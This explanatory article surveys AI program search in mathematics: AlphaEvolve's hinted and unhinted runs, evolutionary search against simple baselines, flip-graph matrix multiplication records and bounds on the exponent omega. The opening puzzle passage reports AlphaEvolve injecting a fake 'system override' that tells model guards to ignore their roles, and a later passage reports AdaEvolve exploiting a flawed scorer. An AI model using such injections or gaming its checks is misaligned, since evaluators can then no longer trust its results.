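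The other game was a logic puzzle with three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. Language models played three guards: one who always lies, one who always tells the truth and one who tells the truth only about a particular door. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. The strategy earned only $83, because the cheap models could not reliably answer its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the score to $94. AlphaEvolve then evolved questions that told the guards to ignore their roles, and a fake "system override" that ordered them to tell the truth earned the full $110.

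A program that checks a list of vectors or adds up tensors cannot be made to ignore its instructions in this way. It can still contain mistakes, but people can find and correct them by reading the code.

### The effect of expert hints

The prompt often affected the results as much as the scoring did. In several experiments, the researchers compared results with and without a hint.

| Problem | Hint | Without it | With it | Best known otherwise |
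|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases: small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n (lower is better) | code for a classical construction | no better than 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.6571 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sums over multiples of any number stay between −2 and 2 | try sequences with a multiplicative pattern | 200 | 380 | 1,160 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, generalizer mode (higher is better) | an earlier construction | 1.5 | about 1.533 | 1.5675 |

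Telling AlphaEvolve that a better answer exists can help it find one. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians can leave out about q^1.5 of the q² points in a q by q grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer for large q. After the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result.

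The researchers also gave AlphaEvolve hints in the search that produced one of the study's more striking records, a set of 112 points in a 64 by 64 grid in which no three form an isosceles triangle. Wagner and a different group of colleagues had earlier found a set of 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but couldn't find such a set in months of trying. The researchers told AlphaEvolve that the best sets are probably close to symmetric, that the axes of symmetry might not meet exactly at the center, and that most points probably lie near the edge. It found the set after a few days. The study reports no run without these hints, so it is unclear how much they helped.

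According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. It gets as much as it can out of the user's advice but keeps to the advice's general idea. For the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, the constructions it found after being given a hint were essentially variations on that hint. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" also seemed to help, though the team does not know why.

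### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

The researchers' main explanation is that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements lead toward a solution, and sometimes performs poorly otherwise. For the cylinders, a score based on distances made the search faster and more successful. That score improves with each step in the right direction, whereas a count of touching pairs would not change until two cylinders met.

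A graded score was not enough for the sequences of +1s and −1s. The score was the length reached before a sum went out of range, plus partial credit for the next position. AlphaEvolve reached only a third of the maximum length, even with the hint. The researchers suggest that advising it to use a SAT solver might have helped, but they did not try this.

AlphaEvolve also missed some constructions that it did not discover by itself. One problem compares the number of differences between members of a set with the number of sums. The best known examples come from a simple geometric shape called a simplex, in many dimensions, and give an exponent of 1.2715. Without hints, AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 within a few hours. In a problem about the distribution of prime numbers, the researchers hid what the task was. AlphaEvolve identified a standard function from number theory as useful, but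 its bound of 0.938 fell short of the known 0.9926.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics, where the difficulty is finding the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It also cannot prove that no better construction exists. It found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, including Sidorenko's in graph theory, possibly because the conjectures are true.

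In one case, a disappointing score led the researchers to discover their own mistake. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of coefficients make a certain inequality true for all polynomials whose roots sum to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out every other pair, but it could not rule out some of them. When they examined its polynomials, they realized they had not fully accounted for the condition on the roots. They proposed two stronger inequalities to match AlphaEvolve's results, and another mathematician later proved both.

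## What the evolutionary loop adds: costs and simpler methods

In DeepMind's tests, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both did worse when every prompt contained only the starting program. Showing the model earlier results evidently helps, but it's unclear from these tests whether a search needs islands, archives and rules for choosing which programs to edit. These systems also have a capable language model, a reliable scoring program and thousands of attempts, which might explain most of their success. In 2026 several groups tested this possibility by comparing evolutionary systems with much simpler methods.

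AlphaEvolve's code is private, so the groups used open successors. OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's design. ShinkaEvolve aims to find solutions in fewer attempts. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes how ShinkaEvolve rejects code that is too similar to earlier code and learns which of several language models to call. CodeEvolve combines islands with prompts that also evolve.

The simpler methods are:

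- **Independent sampling.** The model writes many programs from the same description, and the researchers keep the best.
- **Sequential sampling.** Later prompts include randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores.
- **Hill climbing.** Every prompt contains the best program so far, and a new program replaces it only by scoring at least as well.

### Equal budgets and repeated runs

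Researchers usually compare search methods after the same number of candidate programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, so it is much longer than the problem description alone. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. At OpenEvolve's average of 23,000 tokens, a run of 200 candidates uses about as many tokens as 900 independent samples. Comparing it with 200 samples gives evolution more than four times as many tokens.

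Comparing methods by token count can be a little unfair to evolution, because most of its extra tokens are input. For the three models that Peng and colleagues used in their AgenticEvolve experiments, output tokens cost three to four times as much as input tokens. If both methods were given the same amount of money instead of the same number of tokens, independent sampling would therefore get fewer extra attempts.

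Luck also affects where a search ends up, so one run each is not enough to compare methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve and two other evolutionary systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. One task was the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve had the best average result on this problem, but EvoX was ahead when the comparison used each system's best of 40 runs. On a task about planning data transfers, the same change moved EvoX from last place to first.

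The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied. On a task about scheduling requests to a language model, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. A study that fixes the number of runs and steps in advance can therefore misidentify the better method.

### Evolution against independent sampling

The token study compared the same three systems with 8,000 independent attempts per task. The table gives the range of the three systems' leads in score over the independent attempts. The first two result columns are for GPT-5 mini.

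| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Data transfers | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Request scheduling | 0% | 0% | 6 to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

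With GPT-5 mini and equal token budgets, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the budget is counted. Their averages support a weaker claim, since matching budgets by tokens instead of by number of programs lowered the mean lead only from 9 to 7 percent.

A flawed scoring program had a much larger effect. AdaEvolve at first appeared to score five times as high as independent sampling on transaction scheduling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scoring program had accepted the result. After the researchers excluded such programs, the lead fell to 2 percent. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit.

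A lead of a few percent can still decide whether a result sets a record. The circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. A 4 percent lead on this task is a difference of about 0.1 in the sum, whereas AlphaEvolve's result and the best later ones differ by about 0.0001.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods at equal cost instead. It gave ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and sequential sampling $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, all with Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The results varied, as five of the nine problems show.

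| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn problem (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

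The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost. On the last three problems in the table, and on the first autocorrelation inequality, none of the $20 searches reached even the pre-AlphaEvolve record. These results show that simple methods can keep up with ShinkaEvolve on a small budget, but not that they could have produced AlphaEvolve's records.

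Some evidence from larger budgets comes from AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, according to Aarhus University. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe a basic version in which several provers work independently. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the full version evolves a shared population of unfinished proofs. Gideoni and colleagues note that a very simple version was competitive with the evolutionary one when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

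### An agent that tests hypotheses

Smith's system, The Little Scientist, imitates the scientific method instead of evolution. A single agent states a hypothesis, predicts a score, changes the program, runs it and compares the result with the prediction. When progress stalls, a second agent proposes a different view of the problem. After about 2,100 model calls, the system had written a program for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The program scored 0.842 on a standard measure of how well such patterns separate real sequences from shuffled ones, compared with 0.803 for the widely used tool STREME.

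Smith's comparison of the 2,100 calls with the two million programs in a FunSearch run is misleading, because the problems and models differ and each of Smith's calls started an agent that used 106,000 tokens on average. The calls used 229 million tokens in total and cost a few hundred dollars.

Smith then ran a preregistered test of whether the scientific method had helped. Ten versions of the loop, most with some part removed, each ran ten times with 15 scored attempts per run. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the expected best of 15 independent attempts. The full system averaged 0.803, compared with 0.846 for the independent attempts, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The agent's predictions were also poor, with only 32 to 61 percent of actual scores falling within the predicted range, depending on the version.

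The best version's prompt contained only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and the last attempt. It averaged 0.891, well above independent sampling. But the lead disappeared on genomic data that the search had not used, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve both reached 0.862 on the same data. The experiment covered only one problem and one model, so it can't establish how useful loops are in general, but it is good evidence that explicit hypotheses did not produce Smith's result.

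### Improving a single program

Hill climbing is a useful comparison because it builds on a good program, as evolution does, but keeps no population. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a version that samples 512 edits of the best program from a model, keeps the best result and repeats. With an open model of 20 billion parameters, it took 14 rounds, or 7,168 model responses, to reach a circle packing score of 2.635983. This is the best published result, but it beats the previous one by less than 0.00000001, so the two are probably the same arrangement.

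On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, hill climbing reached 0.380898, better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923 but short of the best known 0.380876. Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several top programs, adding programs unlike the best ones, and running 64 separate populations, but none of these improved on plain hill climbing. Hill climbing beat independent sampling on circle packing and had a better best result on the overlap problem. On sums and differences of sets, the two methods reached the same best score.

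In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with more than 3.1 million model responses. They started from hill climbing and added the components of OpenEvolve one at a time, then did the same for a system based on tree search. In all, they compared 30 configurations on three problems with four models. They ran each configuration five times, with the same number of model responses as the hill-climbing baseline, which they ran 30 or 100 times.

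The most consistent configuration was a slight variant of hill climbing that edits a randomly chosen earlier program 20 percent of the time. It seemed better than the baseline until the researchers corrected for having tested so many configurations. The complete OpenEvolve design ranked last, with an estimated 3 percent chance of beating hill climbing on most of the 12 combinations of model and problem. With five runs per configuration, the test could easily have missed small improvements, but it does not support using the full design by default.

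Some components did help on particular problems. Tree search, for example, improved several results on the Heilbronn problem. Since nobody knows in advance which configuration will suit a problem, Gupta and colleagues started 12 different searches and stopped the weakest ones after a quarter, a half and three quarters of a full run. This approach scored 85.75 percent on average, compared with 84.35 percent for repeated hill climbing on the same budget.

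### Ten records for 28 dollars

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports the cheapest records. At each step, the system, Discovery Loop, calls Claude Fable 5.1 once to write a complete new solver and keeps it only if the total score improves. It ran overnight on a home computer, and the model calls cost $27.72. It beat the records for ten numbers of circles between 101 and 114, by 2.4 to 5.4 percent. Packomania, the website that tracks these records, accepted all ten results.

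Sander's tables show that the starting solver, a standard optimizer with many random starts, had already broken all ten records before the first model call. The model then raised the total over all 12 targets by about 1 percent. So at least three quarters of the gain over the old records came from the starting solver.

The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, so adding a tiny circle to the packing of 101 would have beaten it. Discovery Loop set no record for the well-studied cases of 26 and 32 circles. The run does show that a loop without a population can improve a solver cheaply, but the returns diminished quickly. The first $4.96 raised the total by 0.57, and the remaining $22.76 raised it by 0.02.

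These prices are far below the $800 to $1,400 that DeepMind's researchers estimated for one FunSearch run.

| Search | Cost |
|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, 26 circles | about $12 |
| Gideoni and colleagues, each method on each problem | $20 |
| Sander, ten circle-packing records | $27.72 |
| Beck and colleagues, 26 circles | 4.5 hours on eight H100 graphics processors |
| Smith, DNA patterns | a few hundred dollars |

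The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* also puts the system's cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. Such figures are a poor guide to the price of solving the next problem, because most of the 353 Erdős problems remained unsolved. Sander's system also failed to produce working code in 75 percent of its attempts on a different kind of optimization problem.

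### Where evolution helps

Evolution has its clearest advantage on the Heilbronn problem, where it beat independent sampling with both models tested. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long path of improvement, in which editing a good program keeps making it better. On most of the other tasks, GPT-5 mini could write a program from scratch that was almost as good. Longer searches may also favor evolution. By the end of the token study, doubling the number of independent samples no longer improved circle packing and improved the Heilbronn result by only 1.4 percent, while the evolutionary searches were still improving.

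A small model may need the loop more, because its first attempts are worse. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write control programs for mobile networks, with 64 candidates per run and ten runs per method. Evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few candidates. The two methods were matched on candidates rather than tokens, so the comparison probably overstates evolution's advantage. Evolution's much larger lead with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-5 mini confirms that its benefit depends on the model, but nobody has shown that it always helps weaker models more.

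Evolution can also be worthwhile when scoring is expensive. If each evaluation takes hours, a method that uses more tokens to choose better candidates may be cheaper overall. Peng and colleagues' agents found better programs than OpenEvolve with far fewer evaluations and at a comparable model cost. They also beat an otherwise identical version that could not run its own tests between evaluations. Both versions had islands and an archive, so this part of the gain came from the agents' tests rather than from evolution.

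### Sources of the gains

How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. For the uncertainty inequality, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached AlphaEvolve's 0.3521, a slight improvement on the earlier 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the one from the original search, though it did not set a record.

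Prompts and starting programs also had large effects. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On sums and differences of sets, Beck and colleagues reached only 96 percent of AlphaEvolve's score with starting code that looked for whole numbers below 250. The best known sets are sparse and contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run with a different model, no starting code and a hint that the best sets look like this, they reached 99 percent.

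The comparisons suggest that most of the gains on these tasks come from a capable model, a well-posed problem, a sound scoring program and many attempts. Building on good programs adds further gains when a problem allows a long series of improvements, but there is little evidence that islands and elaborate archives work better than improving a single program.

This conclusion may not extend to the most famous results. None of these studies repeated the search for large cap sets or for the 48-product algorithm, and none had access to AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve found the 48-product algorithm with an optimizer it developed through 15 successive edits, and independent sampling would have had to produce such an optimizer in one attempt. Hill climbing might have found the optimizer, but nobody has reported trying.

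## Multiplying small matrices since the AI records

For small matrices, a search method that uses no AI competes with evolutionary search. Within days of AlphaTensor's result, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used this method to multiply 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 with fewer than AlphaTensor's 96 products. Refined versions of it have since set the records modulo 2 for square matrices of sizes 5, 6 and 7.

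### Flips and reductions

The method starts from any correct algorithm, such as the schoolbook one, and rewrites two products at a time in ways that keep it correct. Let [A, B, C] stand for one product. A is a combination of entries of the first matrix, B is a combination of entries of the second, and C lists the output positions that receive the result, with their signs. If two products share the factor A, then

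[A, B, C] + [A, B′, C′] = [A, B + B′, C] + [A, B′, C′ − C].

The first term on the right contains an extra [A, B′, C], which the second term subtracts. Kauers and Moosbauer call this rewriting a flip. For example, the schoolbook method for 2 by 2 matrices adds ae to the top left entry of the product and af to the top right. After a flip, the method adds a(e + f) to the top left and af to the top right, then subtracts af from the top left, which still receives a(e + f) − af = ae.

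A flip leaves the number of products unchanged, but it can make a reduction possible. Suppose the algorithm already uses a(e + f) for another output position. After the flip it contains that product twice. Because [A, B, C] + [A, B, C′] = [A, B, C + C′], the two copies merge into one, reducing the three products to two.

Each point in the flip graph represents a set of equivalent correct algorithms, and each link represents a flip or a reduction. For 2 by 2 matrices modulo 2, the part of the graph that contains the schoolbook method, limited to algorithms with at most eight products, has 272 points and 1,183 links. Only seven of those links are reductions, and Strassen's method is eight steps from the schoolbook method. For larger matrices the graph is far too big to map, so the program makes random flips and takes a reduction whenever it finds one. A walk of 100 million steps takes minutes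 and almost no memory.

For 3 by 3 matrices, more than 95 percent of walks of up to ten million steps went from the schoolbook method's 27 products to 23, matching Laderman's 1976 record, but no walk reached 22.

### What the method took from AlphaTensor

In *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂^(5×5) is still not the end of the story* (2022), Kauers and Moosbauer reported two algorithms for multiplying matrices modulo 2. For 4 by 4 matrices, they started from the schoolbook method, which uses 64 products, and reached 47 with an algorithm that is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's. For 5 by 5 matrices, searches from the schoolbook method got no lower than 97 products, but searches from AlphaTensor's 96-product algorithm reached 95 within seconds.

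AlphaTensor also changed which problems people thought were worth trying. Kauers and Moosbauer had not tried 4 by 4 matrices before AlphaTensor found a way to multiply them with 47 products. They then matched that number quickly, so low expectations had probably held them back more than lack of technique.

The paper that explained flip graphs also set records for ordinary numbers. It lowered the 5 by 5 record from 98 products to 97, and the record for multiplying a 4 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 5 one from AlphaTensor's 63 to 62. AlphaEvolve later lowered the second record to 61. Sedoglavic and Smirnov (2021) had published the 5 by 5 record of 98 in *The tensor rank of 5×5 matrices multiplication is bounded by 98*, less than two years before AlphaTensor.

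By 2025, flip-graph searches no longer needed to start from AlphaTensor's algorithm. In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, Moosbauer and Poole (2025) started from simple variants of the schoolbook method and reached 93 products, both modulo 2 and for ordinary numbers.

| 5 by 5 matrices | Modulo 2 | Ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sedoglavic and Smirnov, 2021 | 98 | 98 |
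| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 96 | no improvement |
| Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022 | 95 | 97 |
| Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2024 | 94 | no improvement |
| Moosbauer and Poole, 2025 | 93 | 93 |

### Better walks

Arai and colleagues added a way to continue when a walk gets stuck because no sequence of flips leads to a reduction. Their program splits one product into two, so that one of the new pieces shares a factor with some other product. This temporarily adds one product to the algorithm but makes new flips possible.

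Moosbauer and Poole made the search space smaller by considering only algorithms with certain symmetries. Matrix multiplication stays the same if the first matrix, the second matrix and the output exchange roles in a cycle, or if the rows and columns of all three reverse their order. In Strassen's method, these symmetries leave one product unchanged and turn any one of the other six into each of the remaining five, so two products describe the whole algorithm. Moosbauer and Poole applied each flip to three or six pairs of products at once. Their walks can't reach an asymmetric algorithm, but there are far fewer possibilities to explore, and the results are easier to convert from arithmetic modulo 2 to ordinary numbers. The record for 6 by 6 matrices fell from 160 products to 153.

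*Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) added moves between formats, so that a search for one format can start from a good algorithm for a neighboring one.

Faster hardware has helped too. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for graphics processors that takes more than a billion steps per second. The program found a 245-product algorithm for 7 by 7 matrices modulo 2, three products below the previous record. Starting from the schoolbook method for 4 by 4 matrices, it reached 47 products on a single chip in an average of 40 seconds over ten runs. AlphaTensor needed a week of training, but it covered many formats at once, and nobody knew beforehand that 47 was possible.

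Part of that speed comes from checking up to five products that share a factor. If the second factors of some of them add up to zero, one of those products is redundant, and the program removes it without making the flips that would otherwise have led to its removal. The check roughly halved the time for 4 by 4 matrices, but at larger sizes the program rarely finds a redundant product this way.

*Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) describes a more surprising gain, which comes without removing any of the 153 products in Moosbauer and Poole's 6 by 6 algorithm. Sixteen of those products form eight pairs with a common input. When the entries are blocks, each pair multiplies one block by two others, and a program can treat this as a single multiplication of larger matrices. Applying the algorithm three times in a row,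 rotating the roles of the dimensions, creates 8³ = 512 groups of products that each amount to a complete 2 by 2 multiplication. Strassen's method saves one product in each group, so the total for 216 by 216 matrices falls from 153³ = 3,581,577 to 3,581,065.

That saving is tiny, but it grows when the regrouping happens at every level of the recursion. The exponent falls from 2.8075, just above Strassen's, to 2.8019. For 3 by 3 matrices, the same idea lowers the exponent from 2.854 to 2.843 for ordinary numbers, although the algorithm still has 23 products.

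### Making the 48-product algorithm usable

In 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a rational version of AlphaEvolve's 48-product algorithm. It divides only by 2, so it also works modulo any odd number. Later work has focused on its accuracy and the number of additions.

Fast algorithms tend to lose accuracy, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) attribute in *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication* to terms that have to cancel and to growing coefficients. For example, Strassen's method adds dh and later subtracts it when calculating the top-left entry, ae + bg. If dh is a million times larger than the answer, its rounding error can swamp the result even though dh itself cancels. In 2026 the same researchers published a 48-product version with smaller errors, but another version needs fewer additions.

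The additions matter because every level of the recursion repeats them on whole blocks. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced the additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants from 315 to 204. If F(n) is the total number of operations for n by n matrices, then

F(n) = 48 F(n/4) + 204 (n/4)².

For large n this comes to about 7.375 × n^2.7925. The leading constant is 1 + 204/(48 − 16), so removing one addition lowers it by 1/32.

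| Version | Additions and scalings per step | Leading constant |
|---|---|---|
| First rational version, 2025 | 315 | 10.84 |
| More accurate version, 2026 | 262 | 9.19 |
| Cheapest direct version, October 2026 | 204 | 7.38 |
| With conversion of the inputs and output, October 2026 | 96 | 5.67 |
| Strassen's method applied twice, best direct version | 156 | 5.73 |

The version with conversion rewrites both matrices once at the start, storing certain sums in place of the original entries. It works in that form through all levels, then converts the result back. Conversion is a small share of the total work for very large matrices but a large share for small ones.

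Strassen's method has a slightly larger exponent but a smaller constant, so it needs fewer operations until the matrices are large enough. If both methods split down to single numbers, the direct 48-product version needs fewer operations than the best direct version of Strassen's only once n reaches 4¹³, or about 67 million. If both use conversion, the crossover comes at about n = 65,000. Programs normally stop splitting much earlier and pass the small blocks to a standard routine, so these counts are only a rough guide.

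Dumas and colleagues report no measured gain in speed and leave timing experiments to future work. In *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Benson and Ballard (2014) showed that other fast algorithms can outperform manufacturers' standard routines on matrices of modest size. They also found that the best algorithm depends on the shape of the matrices as well as their size. The 48-product algorithm may be useful for some shapes and chips, but operation counts alone cannot show whether it is.

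### Who holds the records

Université de Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* is an online catalogue with a page for each format. A few of its entries show how varied the record holders are.

| Format | Products | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 3 times 3 by 5 | 25 | Hopcroft and Kerr, 1971 | derivation by hand |
| 3 by 5 times 5 by 5 | 58 | Sedoglavic and Smirnov, 2021 | numerical optimization |
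| 4 by 5 times 5 by 5 | 76 | AlphaTensor, 2022 | AI |
| 4 by 4 times 4 by 4 | 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | AI, then made rational by people |
| 5 by 5 times 5 by 7 | 127 | Kauers and Wood, 2025 | flip graph |
| 5 by 5 times 5 by 13 | 227 | Perminov, 2026 | flip graph |
| 5 by 5 times 5 by 11 | 203 | 93 + 110 | two smaller algorithms side by side |

The last entry splits the second matrix into blocks of five and six columns and uses Moosbauer and Poole's 93-product algorithm for the first block. One good algorithm can therefore improve several other formats without further search.

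The record for multiplying 3 by 3 matrices is still 23 products, but researchers have competed to reduce the number of additions. Between August 2025 and July 2026 that number fell from 60 to 59, 58, 56 and then 55. Karunaratne and Idamekorala (2026), in *55 Additions Suffice for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication at Rank 23*, reached 55 with AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were first looking for an algorithm with 22 products. When they found none, Karunaratne and Idamekorala redirected them to the additions. The agents reordered the sums in an existing 23-product algorithm of Perminov's to use fewer additions, and showed by exhaustive search that this particular algorithm needs at least 55. The schoolbook method uses 45 operations in total and the new one uses 78, so the saving again appears only when the entries are large blocks.

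### New ideas and renewed interest

Outside researchers have built on both AI results. Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's 96-product algorithm and reduced it to 95 products, and Dumas and collaborators have been improving AlphaEvolve's 48-product algorithm for more than a year.

The pace of the work has also risen. Progress on 4 by 4 matrices had stalled for 50 years, but researchers were already advancing on other sizes, with thousands of new 3 by 3 algorithms in 2019 and the 5 by 5 record in 2021. Medley and colleagues' review of flip-graph research lists one follow-up from 2024 and five from 2025. AlphaTensor's publicity may have attracted some of these researchers, but flip graphs are also easy to program and need little computing power, which could explain much of the activity even without the publicity.

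Most of the new ideas came from people. Flips, splits, symmetric walks and the regrouping of products are not based on how AlphaTensor or AlphaEvolve work internally, and the work on symmetry continues studies that predate both systems. The AI systems contributed particular algorithms and showed that 49 products was not the limit.

AlphaEvolve's contribution would have been harder to replace than AlphaTensor's. Flip-graph searches usually run modulo 2 and then convert the result to arithmetic modulo 4, 8 and so on, until they can recover ordinary fractions. This procedure can produce fractions with odd denominators but never one half. The rational 48-product algorithm divides by 2, so the usual flip-graph procedure could not have found it in that form. AlphaEvolve's optimizer worked directly with complex numbers and rounded to halves, so it could find algorithms that the other searches missed.

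### Are 47 products enough?

Nobody knows whether 47 products suffice to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices over the complex numbers. Epoch AI still listed the question as unsolved in August 2026, and in October Dumas and colleagues gave 48 as the best result outside arithmetic modulo 2. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that 48 is optimal. An answer has to give exact coefficients, not rounded decimals, so that a computer can check it completely.

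Converting a known solution modulo 2 looks unpromising, because the conversion failed for every 47-product algorithm that Kauers and Moosbauer tested. A direct search over complex or rational numbers remains possible. Epoch AI warns that such a search might succeed through computing power alone and bring no mathematical insight.

A 47-product algorithm for 4 by 4 matrices would lower the exponent from 2.7925 to about 2.7773. Researchers have already reached a lower exponent without AI by starting from larger blocks. *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication by Trilinear Aggregation* (Schwartz and Zwecher, 2025) refined a technique that Victor Pan used in 1982 and reached 2.7732 with an algorithm for 44 by 44 matrices. To beat that exponent with 4 by 4 matrices, a search would have to find an algorithm that uses 46 products.

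## The exponent of matrix multiplication: search compared with proof

The exponent of 2.7732 from 44 by 44 matrices is low for an algorithm with blocks of manageable size, but it is far above the best bound on ω. Researchers bound ω with constructions that save work only for enormous matrices. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities used AlphaEvolve's program search to lower that bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In early October, OpenAI released a model's proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4.

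### The laser method as an optimization problem

The August result uses the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986. The method starts from a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute and contains several tiny matrix products that share variables. Taking a high power of this tensor corresponds to nesting the computation inside itself many times, as with Strassen's table, and combines the tiny products into a vast number of large ones. Setting some variables to zero removes products until the remaining ones no longer share variables, and their number and size give a bound on ω.

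The simplest example from Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 paper shows the arithmetic. One version of their tensor has three pieces, each as small as multiplying eight numbers by a single number. Three quantities describe its Nth power when N is large:

- **Cost:** computing it takes about 10^N multiplications, or 2^(3.322N).
- **Size:** a product that uses each of the three pieces N/3 times multiplies square matrices of size 8^(N/3), or 2^N.
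- **Number:** about 2^(0.918N) of these products are left once the overlaps are gone.

Schönhage proved in 1981 that an efficient way to compute many independent matrix products always leads to an efficient way to compute one large product. In this example, 2^(0.918N) × (2^N)^ω therefore cannot exceed 2^(3.322N), so ω is at most 3.322 − 0.918 = 2.404.

The pieces do not have to be used equally often. Tensors with more kinds of pieces give better bounds, though the best proportions are not obvious. Starting with a tensor that is already a power of a simpler one also improves the bound, because each piece can then be split again. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, write the whole problem as a tree. Each branching point holds probabilities that specify how often to split a piece in each possible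 way. A computer uses these probabilities to calculate the number and size of the surviving products, which give a bound on ω.

A theorem in the 2025 record paper guarantees that every permitted choice of probabilities gives a true bound, though a poor choice gives a weak one. As with the packing problems, the search can therefore be approximate as long as the final check is exact. One quantity in the calculation, a maximum entropy, has no formula, but replacing it with any larger value keeps the bound true, though it may weaken it.

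### What AlphaEvolve added

The 2025 record used the fourth power of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, which required choosing about 25,000 probabilities and other parameters. The next step up, the eighth power, has about seven million. Dupont and colleagues rewrote the problem so that gradient descent could handle this size on parallel hardware, and that alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimization program, much as in the search that found the 48-product algorithm. This raised the total reduction to about 0.000162, of which AlphaEvolve contributed about two fifths. The team included Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, who had also helped set the previous record.

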